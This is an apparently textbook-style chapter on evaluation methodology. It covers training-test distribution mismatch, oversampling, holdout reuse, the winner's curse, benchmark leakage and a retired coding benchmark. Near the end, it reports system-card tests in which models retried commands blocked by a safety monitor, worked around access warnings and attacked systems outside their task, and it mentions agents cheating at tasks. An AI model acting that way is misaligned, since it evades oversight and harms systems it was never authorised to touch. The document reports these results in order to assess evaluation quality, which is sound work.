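Besides changing how many examples of each kind the learner sees, a training distribution can also help by providing more informative examples. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* uses this possibility to answer an objection to earlier work, which had shown benefits from mismatched training only for particular learning methods. The objection is that perhaps those methods were poor, and a learner designed for the matched data would have done at least as well.

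Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that training on the test distribution is not always best. The theorem concerns efficient learners, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, there is a learning problem and a test distribution for which no efficient learner can succeed when trained on the test distribution, but an efficient learner can succeed when trained on a different one.

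In one of the constructions, the learner has to predict a yes-or-no function of *n*-bit strings, which is determined by a secret *n*-bit key. On each of *n* special inputs, the function's value is a different bit of the key. On all other inputs, the values look random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing time. The test draws inputs uniformly from all 2ⁿ strings. If *n* is 100, the chance that a random input is special is less than one in 10²⁸, so a learner trained on data drawn the same way will almost certainly never see one. A learner trained only on the special inputs soon sees the whole key and can then compute every answer.

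This proves that matching is not always best, even for the best efficient learner. It does not show how often mismatch helps in practice. Pérez-Guijarro calls an earlier version of the construction somewhat artificial and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The result also depends on limiting computing time, since a learner with unlimited time could work out the function from a moderate number of matched examples.

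*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) gives a less contrived example using ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear models. Examples from a shifted distribution can be more informative than the same number from the target distribution, because they put more weight on high-frequency, or fine-grained, features. If the shift instead puts less weight on these features, the developer needs many more shifted examples than target examples, by a factor that grows with the size of the dataset, before adding them makes the model improve at a faster rate.

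### How often a mismatch helps

The claim that mismatched training can be better goes back at least to González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*. They argued that the benefit does not depend on the particular function the learner is trying to predict. Their claim was about ordinary supervised learning, in which the developer picks the training distribution without feedback from earlier examples. A useful difference between training and test data was already unsurprising in active learning, where the learner chooses its next examples after seeing earlier answers.

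González's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), describes the simulations. González used 31 distributions over the interval from −1 to 1, including a uniform one and several bell-shaped ones, and tested every pairing of a training distribution with a test distribution. The classification experiments used 1,000 randomly generated target functions per pairing and 100 datasets per function. In 14% of pairings, training on a different distribution gave better results in most runs than training on the test distribution. In regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, the figure was 21%.

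Medvedev and colleagues prove that if there are at least three kinds of task and no transfer between them, some mismatched mixture is almost always better than a matched one. This is consistent with González's percentages, because the theorem is about the best mixture, while the percentages describe mismatches taken from a list. A developer who departs from the deployment mixture without a good reason will probably do worse. Pérez-Guijarro also notes that differences between training and test data usually degrade performance.

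A change to the training mixture that helps in one setting can hurt in another. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) examines training methods that even out class proportions as a side effect. On a yearbook photo dataset, these methods helped models trained on pictures from 1930–1970 classify pictures from 1970–2010, in which the classes were more balanced. With the two periods swapped, the test data were less balanced than the training data, and the same methods made the results worse.

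Extra examples of a rare kind can also make a model overestimate how common that kind is. Suppose the shop's assistant learns exact probabilities from its training data, which differs from deployment only in the share of danger reports. Raising that share from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds that any given message is a danger report by (20/80) / (1/99), or about 25. In real use, 4% of messages saying that a charger "feels warm" might be danger reports, but the assistant would put the probability at 51%. The shop may accept some false alarms, because a second look by staff costs less than a fire. But if the assistant sent only 5% of order queries to the danger team, the team would get 300 false alarms in a week of 10,000 conversations, compared with 100 real reports.

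### When oversampling goes wrong

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) trained a model to grade how safely chatbots respond to vulnerable users. It scores each response on six aspects, including whether the chatbot handles a crisis well, stays within its competence when giving advice, and avoids encouraging emotional dependence, which they call boundary safety. Only about 17% of the responses in their data were failures, so they included each failure three times in the training data to help the grader catch more of them.

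Of the failed responses, 92% failed on advice or boundary safety, two of the six aspects, and 69% failed on nothing else. Tripling all failures therefore mostly added failures on these two aspects. In the resulting training set, 36% of responses failed on boundary safety and 13% on advice, compared with true rates of 17% and 6%. The grader learned to mark responses down on both aspects indiscriminately.

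They fixed this with stratified oversampling, repeating only the rarer failures, which were on other aspects, and leaving advice and boundary failures at their natural frequency. The table compares the two versions with the original model. All figures except those in the last row measure agreement with the target scores, where 1 is perfect.

| | Original model | All failures tripled | Only rarer failures repeated |
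|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Boundary safety | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Advice safety | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

When they tripled all failures, the overall score hardly changed and the share of failures caught even rose, so the damage was visible only in the separate scores. The repair restored most of the lost agreement, though agreement on advice and boundary safety stayed slightly below the original model's. The target scores combine three commercial models' ratings, with weights based on one psychologist's judgments, so the table shows how well the grader learned its target rather than how accurate it is.

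The shop could make the same mistake by tripling every conversation that ended in a complaint. If most complaints came from disputed charges, this would mainly add disputes to the training data, and the assistant might learn to respond to every dispute as if it would end in a complaint. Before repeating a group of examples, developers should count what else the group contains.

### Mixtures that differ by design

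*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that score the quality of generated text in many languages. It uses deliberately different mixtures for the training, development and test sets, which contain 539,015, 24,524 and 8,617 examples respectively.

| Task | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 41.1% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Summarisation | 18.3% | 43.1% | 23.6% |
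| Question answering | 17.5% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Chat | 14.3% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Headlines | 6.1% | 11.5% | 23.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 2.8% | 0% | 5.8% |

Alam and colleagues explain that they built the training set to get as many examples as possible across tasks and languages, and the test set to cover varied kinds of text. Both aims are reasonable, but the development set contains no translations, even though they make up more than a tenth of the test set. Developers who used the development set to choose between versions would not notice if a change made the scoring of translations worse. Alam and colleagues also don't claim that the test set matches any product's traffic, so its average can't be used to forecast performance in deployment.

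The training and test sets differ in more than their shares of tasks. GPT-4.1 graded the training examples, and people graded the test examples. For summaries, the average informativeness score was 1.6 out of 5 in training and 4.2 in the test, a difference that matching the task shares would not have removed.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that serves more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech and handles 116 million requests a month. For the model's general training, the team took about 80% of the examples from a public collection of Russian instructions and only 20% from the company's logs, although it could have used the logs to match the company's traffic. New applications appear all the time, so the model also has to handle requests that the logs don't yet contain.

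The team also reduced the share of the most common requests within the company's own data. Many applications send the same template repeatedly with different names or numbers filled in. The team allocated examples in proportion to the square root of each template's count, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many examples as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. This has the same form as the square-root rule from the exam, but the team chose it to make the sample more varied without moving too far from real traffic.

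Requests that involve tools, such as database lookups, make up about 12% of the traffic, but the team trained a separate copy of the model for them because tool use was one of three weaknesses they had found in production. This copy's training data were 70% English and 30% Russian, although the company's benchmarks come from Russian-language traffic. The team also added requests for which no available tool was suitable, after finding that the model tended to call a tool in uncertain cases.

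They trained two other copies, one for general requests and one for following detailed instructions, and then merged the weights of all three into a single model. Their measurements show how little the training transferred:

| Version | General requests (company test) | Following instructions | Tool use in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before specialised training | 66.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 |
| General copy | 70.7 | 77.3 | 55.6 |
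| Instructions copy | 64.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| Tools copy | 62.7 | 78.4 | 66.7 |
| Merged model | 69.6 | 79.9 | 66.0 |

Each copy improved most on its own task, and the tools copy lost more than three points on general requests. Novikov's assumption of no transfer is therefore roughly right at this stage of training, except that it also rules out the losses. When Tsymboi and colleagues trained one model on all three goals together from the same starting point, its score for tool use in Russian reached only 60.9. Joint training from a different starting point roughly matched the merged model but required 1.7 times the training budget.

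The 20% of company data helped on the company's test of general requests, where the version in use scored 69.6 and a version trained without that data scored 66.8. The two scored similarly on most other tests. The original model, Qwen3-32B, scored 59.5 on the test of general requests, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. The team did not train a version on a mixture that copied the traffic, so the results don't show that the proportions they chose were the best available.

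### Finding a mixture by experiment

Automatic methods can choose a mixture, for example by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture will work best for a large model. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods for language models and found that none consistently did better than stratified sampling, which fixes each group's share without any search. A small team can therefore reasonably start with a few hand-picked mixtures.

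The shop could train one version on the deployment shares, one on the square-root shares and one on its current mixture, in which a fifth of the examples are danger reports. All three training sets should have the same number of examples, so that differences in the results aren't due to the amount of data. The shop can measure each version's failure rate on each kind of conversation in the development set, and combine the rates twice, once with deployment shares and once with harm weights. It also needs to count how many order queries each version wrongly treats as danger reports, since that is the most likely side effect of its current mixture. A kind of task should get a larger share because of its frequency, difficulty or potential harm in use. Giving it more because it appears in the protected evaluation can raise the score by more than the assistant improves in use.

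## Keeping development work away from the protected evaluation

The shop's developers run the development set repeatedly to choose between training mixtures. They keep the changes that raise the score, including some that raised it only by luck on these particular conversations. The protected evaluation can measure the assistant without this luck, but only if the developers never need it for their daily work. The shop should therefore start by giving them a good development set.

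### What a development set should contain

To choose well between versions, developers need conversations like those in deployment. If the development set has too many disputes and danger reports, they can correct for this by weighting the results for each kind of conversation by its share of deployment conversations, but this doesn't correct for having picked the hardest cases within each kind.

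Developers need many failures to study in order to find faults, but a deployment-like sample contains few. In 600 such conversations, the assistant would fail about 31 times, and only about two of those would involve danger reports. The shop could combine 600 recent conversations in their natural proportions with 400 known failures, such as conversations that led to complaints, and report a separate score for each set.

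OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes several collections of known failures. One contains conversations in which earlier models did not respond ideally, and another contains answers that users flagged as false. OpenAI warns that error rates on these collections do not represent average traffic. The company also reruns attacks that worked in previous rounds of testing to check whether the new model resists them.

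A collection of known failures can also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose two versions each fail on 6% of returns, and their failures are unrelated. If the developers collect 100 returns that the old version got wrong, the old version will fail on all of them and the new one on about six, so the new version will look far better although the two are equally good. OpenAI notes this effect in its test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Older models score lower because the attackers developed the prompts against them. Developers can reduce the distortion by collecting failures from every version they compare, and they should check any apparent gain on the deployment-like conversations.

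A program makes some choices, such as when to stop training, and may check the score thousands of times to do so. The safeguards that Dhar and colleagues found in the literature include a separate tuning set for such choices, so that the development set stays reliable for longer.

### How picking the best version inflates its score

Suppose the developers build 100 versions that are all equally good and would each get 70% of cases right in the long run. They score every version on the same 500 items, and the versions make their errors independently. The scores scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of

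√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 2.05 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring version will score about 70 + 2.51 × 2.05 = 75.1%, or 5 points above its true accuracy. On new items, it will get 70% right, like the others.

The table gives the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions and items.

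| Versions compared | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Versions of one assistant usually fail on many of the same items, which reduces the inflation. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large (√(1 − 0.75) = 0.5), or 2.6 points for 100 versions and 500 items. If some versions really are better than others, the top-scoring version is probably one of the better ones, but its score is still too high on average.

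Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to public rankings of language models, where scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. It resamples the test tasks many times to correct the scores and show how often each model takes each rank. It then groups models that frequently swap places into one tier.

The effect is stronger when a company can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A few companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the best one. In a simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a competitor that had submitted a single model.

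A company can also select among settings of one model. Fortune (2026) quoted a disclaimer on OpenAI's blog saying that the launch scores for GPT-6 Astra were "the maximum at any effort". Effort is how much the model reasons before answering. A buyer who runs the model at one fixed effort may get lower scores, partly because some settings suit some tests better and partly because of the winner's curse.

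The shop can avoid the inflation by choosing the winner on the development set and then scoring only that version on the protected evaluation. The winner's luck on the development set doesn't carry over to items that played no part in the choice, however many versions the developers tried. If they instead scored five equally good finalists on 500 protected items and released the top scorer, its score would again be inflated, by up to 2.4 points.

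### The reusable holdout

Correcting a score is fairly easy if the developers fix the list of versions in advance. In practice, they look at each result before deciding what to try next, and this can inflate scores much more than choosing from a fixed list.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues use artificial data to demonstrate the problem in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every record by the equivalent of a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They used half the records for training and withheld the other half as a holdout set. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training half, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout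 but 50% on fresh data.

Picking the best of 10,000 useless classifiers on a holdout of this size would inflate the score by only about 2 points. The analyst's score rose by 13 points because each check on the holdout revealed a little about its chance patterns, and the classifier combined what hundreds of checks revealed.

Their remedy is the reusable holdout. A program called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the holdout set and handles each question, such as the accuracy of a new version, as follows:

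1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the training answer is about right.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

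Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points kept the simulated analyst from overfitting, but a reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. When the experimenters made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The number of questions the program can answer correctly grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves this for holdout items drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

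The shop would have to adapt the method because its training mixture deliberately differs from its protected evaluation. The answers from the two would nearly always differ, which would soon use up the budget. The theorem holds with any other dataset in place of the training set, so the shop could use the deployment-like part of its development set.

The size of the holdout is a harder obstacle. Even with a budget of one, the theorem requires about ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*² items, times an unspecified constant, where *m* is the number of questions, *τ* the tolerated error and *β* the accepted risk of a wrong answer. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 3 points and a risk of 5%, this is about 8,400 items before the constant. The experiment worked with looser settings than the proof requires, so the method may help with smaller holdouts, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

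A small team can instead limit itself to pass-or-fail answers from the protected evaluation. Dwork and colleagues show that such answers are safer because they convey so little information. If a version was chosen without looking at the protected evaluation, the chance that its score on 500 items is at least 10 percentage points too high is at most e^(−2 × 500 × 0.1²), or 0.0045%. Ten pass-or-fail answers can come out in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so if the developers chose the version after seeing ten answers, the upper limit on that chance is 1,024 times as large, or 4.6%. Ten exact scores can come out in 501¹⁰ ways, which is too many for the same argument to give a useful limit.

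### Locating a problem from a chain of error rates

If the developers measure the system's error rate on several collections ranging from training data to real use, the change from each collection to the next suggests where the problem is. For example, the error rate might be 1% on items the system trained on, 2% on unseen items from the training mixture, 9% on the development set, 12% on the protected evaluation and 18% in use.

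| Step | Error rates | What changes | Possible causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items to unseen items from the same mixture | 1% to 2% | Whether the system has seen the items | Memorised answers |
| Training mixture to development set | 2% to 9% | Kinds of task and their difficulty | Tasks that are rare or missing in training, or harder cases |
| Development set to protected evaluation | 9% to 12% | Whether developers have worked with the items | Overfitting to the development set, harder protected items, or chance |
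| Protected evaluation to use | 12% to 18% | Test conditions give way to real ones | Changed tasks, an unrepresentative sample, faulty tools, or a different way of counting failures |

The largest gap in this chain, 7 points, is between the training mixture and the development set. More data from the same mixture would hardly help, because the system already handles 98% of its unseen items correctly. The developers should find out which kinds of task the system gets wrong in the development set and add training examples of those kinds.

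The 3-point gap between development and protected evaluation may be due to chance. With 500 items in each, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. The developers can investigate further by testing the system on new items from the same source as the development set. If the system fails on 12% of these, they have probably overfitted to the original development items. If it fails on 9%, the protected items are probably harder.

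To investigate the last gap, the shop can replay recent real conversations under test conditions. If 18% still fail, the tasks have changed or the protected evaluation never represented them. If only 12% fail, the problem is more likely in the live system, for example because the order database responds too slowly.

If protected items leak into the training data, the error rate on the protected evaluation falls. This shrinks the gap between the development and protected evaluation error rates and widens the gap between the protected evaluation and deployment error rates. The developers may then blame the wider gap on a change in their customers, when the fault is in their own test.

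The shop should also weight all the results by deployment shares before interpreting the gaps from development onwards. Its assistant's 14.0% on the development set becomes 5.1% when weighted this way, so a measured 8% in use would be a warning sign, even though it is less than 14%.

### When filtering makes development easier than the test

Two collections from the same source can differ in difficulty even if they share no items. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that decides when a cheap AI model should consult a more expensive one. For one experiment, they split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 39 for development and 50 for the final test.

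They then ran each of the two models three times on the 39 development tasks and removed the 12 that neither model ever solved. The untouched test set had 15 such tasks out of 50. The original split had therefore been fair, with 31% unsolved tasks in the development set and 30% in the test set, but the filter reduced the development share to zero.

The filter made sense for training because the controller learns from whether a task succeeds, and it can learn little about when advice helps from a task that always fails. But success rates on the remaining 27 tasks are a poor guide to performance on the final test. The expensive model alone solved 51.3% of the test tasks, and would have solved about 73% if the same filter had removed the 15 unsolved ones.

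Sowietzki and colleagues disclose all of this. They expect the mismatch to make the controller request more advice on the harder test tasks, which raises the reported cost and so doesn't make their system look better on that measure. If a team instead filtered the test set but not the development set, its results would overstate how well its system performs. Developers who remove items from one collection should count how many similar items remain in the other.

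### Levels of leakage

Information about the protected evaluation can reach a system in ways other than copied items. The table lists six levels, from most to least obvious.

| What leaks | Example at the shop | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | One conversation is in both the training data and the protected evaluation | Compare identifiers and exact text |
| Near-copies | The same conversation appears again with another name and order number | Search for similar wording and meaning, and check the matches by hand |
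| Shared sources or users | A customer writes three times about one lost parcel | Keep all of a customer's conversations in the same collection |
| Shared templates | A language model writes 50 danger reports from one outline | Keep everything made from one template in the same collection |
| Shared task families | Training and protected evaluation both cover overheating batteries | Withhold whole families, or claim success only on familiar ones |
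| Feedback from repeated scoring | Developers adjust the assistant after each protected score | Limit and log the scores, and give pass-or-fail answers |

To find identical items in the development and evaluation sets, a team should compare the items themselves. Sowietzki and colleagues checked every task's identifier instead of relying on the names of the official splits, and found no overlap in any of their three benchmarks.

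Near-copies are harder to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which introduces a test of how AI agents cheat at machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that paraphrased test items get past filters that look for matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about 5 million pairs, too many for people to read. The check combined searches for identical passages and near-duplicates with an assessment of meaning. It used the full text of each task, because a summary could hide a match, but left out answers and scoring criteria.

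Shared sources can inflate a score even if every item is new. If a customer's first message about a lost parcel is in the training data and the third is in the protected evaluation, the assistant may have learned the answer from the first. *BAITBENCH* cites a survey of several research fields in which this was one of the most common types of leakage. Splitting conversations at random will almost inevitably put some customers in both sets, so the shop should randomly assign each customer, with all their messages, to one set. If it also takes the protected conversations from a later period than the training data, the split resembles deployment, when the assistant handles conversations that took place after its training.

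Besides causing leakage, templates make a test look larger than it is. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) describes a test with 160 outputs for each version of a model, 40 of them rated. All the outputs came from eight templates, each run 20 times. The paper warns that the 40 rated outputs are not independent tasks, and that its confidence intervals don't account for the grouping by template. If a model handles one template badly, it may fail on every output from that template.

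The same paper illustrates leakage through task families. Its 1,063 training prompts belong to the same families as the test prompts, and the public record contains no formal check for shared items. The paper therefore claims separation only for five withheld examples.

The two collections can safely share a family if the claim is about that family. The shop wants to know how the assistant handles returns, so both collections should include returns. But if the shop wants to claim that the assistant will recognise dangers from products the shop has never sold, it should leave one type of danger, such as gas leaks from heaters, out of training and test the assistant on that.

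OpenAI used this safeguard in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. AI attackers wrote the prompts, and half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A model that had only learned to recognise the attackers used in its training would do worse on this half.

### A benchmark retired for leakage

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. In each, an AI system has to fix a fault that human programmers have already fixed. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and companies regularly reported scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and advised others to stop as well.

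To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the human programmers' fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

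OpenAI also found that many problems were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the whole set, the automatic tests or the description had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the description didn't mention.

These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from leakage. A capable programmer who has never seen the official fix will fail such a test, while a model that remembers the fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the approximate software version that introduced it. The investigation shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

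OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and having experts write new problems in private. It also asks developers to filter out training data that contains canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material. A canary string works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the problems without it.

OpenAI first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its search had found much less leakage. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew this advice, after an audit led the company to estimate that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. By then, the best models' score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A replacement for a leaked test therefore needs its own check for faulty items before use.

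### Training on the test task

Training a system on tasks like those in a test can raise its score, even if the training data include none of the test's items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this effect in 56 base models, which are language models not yet specially trained to follow instructions. It used the benchmarks MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems).

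They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe training practices that resemble preparation for such tests. To separate this effect from the effect of more computing power, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + noise

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *c*ₑ is the log of the computation below which a model only guesses, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computation. *θ* was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

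They then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematical problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Most older models improved greatly, while newer ones improved little, presumably because they had already had such training.

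Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave task training to only some copies of the older models, which produced gaps much like those between newer and older models. In the second, they changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions appeared as multiple choice.

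| Comparison | Gap before equal training, in points | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

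Memorised test items can't easily explain the results on ARC and HellaSwag, because both formats used the same questions. The newer models had become better at multiple choice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving all models the same preparation before comparing them, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task.

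Whether the training is a fault depends on what people take the score to mean. If they read an MMLU score as a measure of knowledge, a model's practice at multiple choice makes the score misleading. The newer models' lead on MMLU also nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the multiple-choice format. The shop's protected evaluation, by contrast, consists of the work that the assistant will do, so training it on returns is legitimate preparation. It would be a fault to teach the assistant something that helps only on the test, such as opening every reply to a danger report with a phrase that the grading program checks for. Developers can ask whether they would still want the training if the evaluation did not exist.

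Equal preparation suits a buyer who plans to train the chosen model further on their own tasks. A buyer who will use a model as delivered should compare the models as they are, on tasks from the intended use, because each developer's preparation is part of the product. Equal preparation also requires training every model in the comparison, which the owners of closed models may not allow.

The newer models could still be better to use. The results compare models at equal training computation, and some newer models are much smaller than older ones that took as much computation to train. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion and takes far less computation to run.

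### Tests built after training

If a developer writes a test after training has finished, none of the test's items can have been in the training data. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. These evaluations check whether a model respects the limits that users and developers set. The table lists three of them, with the share of trials in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke the rules at their highest reasoning effort.

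| What the model might do wrong | Relation to Astra's training | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry or bypass a command that a safety monitor has blocked | Built after training | 5% | 0% |
| Work around a warning such as "access denied" | Built after training | 64% | 19% |
| Attack a planted system outside its task during very hard hacking exercises | No training tasks aimed at this test, but training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere | 55.4% | 0% |

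OpenAI designed the third test after earlier models, working on similar exercises, attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not say in the card that it built this test after Astra's training. It claims that the model had to apply what it had learned from other tasks to an unfamiliar temptation.

The clarification lets readers judge what level of leakage is possible for each test. The first two tests cannot have leaked as items or near-copies, but they may still belong to familiar task families, because OpenAI also trains its models to behave sensibly in work environments. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra did not memorise the answers, but weaker evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

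The same card reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra's behavior depended strongly on the instructions. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when they did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, and OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about being graded to contaminated tests.

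A test written after training has this advantage only for the first model evaluated on it. OpenAI can use what it learned from these three tests to train Astra's successors, and for those models the tests will be closer to a development set.

### Who may see the protected items, and when to retire them

The people who choose training data, write the assistant's instructions or fix faults should not see the protected items, so other people have to write, label and grade them. In a small company where the same few people do everything, a contractor could keep the items and run the evaluation. Developers can receive the overall result, and results for each kind of conversation if there are enough cases, but not individual conversations.

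The shop should decide before the first run how often it will score the protected evaluation, for example once for each version it seriously intends to release. It should log every run with the date, the version, the reason and the people who saw the result. If a version fails and the developers submit a repaired one, anyone reading the new result should know that it comes from a second run. The log also helps if a company must show a regulator that its test data stayed independent.

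Protected conversations can also leak into training by accident. If the shop runs them through its live chat system, they end up in the logs from which it takes next year's training data. The shop should mark these conversations and exclude them.

Developers sometimes have to look at a protected item because a failure on it is too serious to leave unexplained. Once they use an item to fix the assistant, it belongs in the development set. Suppose the assistant fails on 60 of 500 protected conversations, or 12%. The developers read 20 of these failures and fix only those. The measured failure rate falls to 8%, but if each fix works only for its own conversation, the assistant still fails on almost 12% of new ones.

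Replacing only those 20 conversations would not solve the problem, because it would swap failures for ordinary conversations. The remaining 480 include 40 failures, and 20 new conversations would add two or three more. The measured failure rate would therefore fall from 12% to about 8.5% even if nobody had repaired anything.

The shop should therefore retire whole batches. With 2,000 protected conversations, it could form four random batches of 500 and use one for each release. After each release decision, the developers may read the entire batch, including the successes, and add it to the development set, while the shop collects a new batch from recent conversations. Each result is less precise, with twice the standard error of a result from all 2,000 conversations.

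## Drawing a representative sample and estimating the failure rate

The shop can estimate its failure rate by grading a few hundred conversations, as long as it chooses them at random. It then knows how likely each conversation was to be chosen, so it can calculate how far the estimate may be from the rate among all its conversations.

### The procedure

1. List the population, for example the 40,000 conversations in the logs of the last four weeks. The estimate covers only what is on the list, so it can't correct for missing users or later drift.
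2. Choose the unit, which for the shop is the conversation.
3. Number the units and let a computer draw 1,000 at random. Each conversation then has an inclusion probability of 1,000/40,000, or 2.5%.
4. Run the assistant on every case drawn and grade the results by a definition of failure written in advance.
5. Calculate the share of failures.
6. State how uncertain that share is.

The fourth step needs care because the recorded customers were talking to an older assistant. The shop can have the new version write one reply in each recording, as OpenAI does in its forecasts, but this would measure how often replies fail rather than how often conversations fail. A supervised trial with live customers would measure how often conversations fail.

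Graders must also keep long or confusing cases, since these fail more often than most. If they find 51 failures in 1,000 conversations and can't decide about another 30, the shop should report that the failure rate in the sample is between 5.1% and 8.1%.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, add a step before all of these, in which the company sets the worst result it will accept. They tried their procedure on two industrial systems, one of which had to catch at least 98% of fraudulent card payments. They estimate the uncertainty in the score by bootstrapping, in which a program draws 1,000 new samples with replacement from the graded cases and records how much the score varies.

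They then divide the distance between the average score and the limit by the distance between the average and the end of its 95% interval nearer the limit. If a system scores 89%, with an interval from 87% to 91%, and the limit is 88%, the index is 1/2. An index below 1 counts as unacceptable, so this system fails even though its average is above the limit. They call an index above 2 excellent, which is questionable because the interval narrows as the sample grows, so grading four times as many cases can double the index without any improvement in the system.

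### The standard error

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to the next. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

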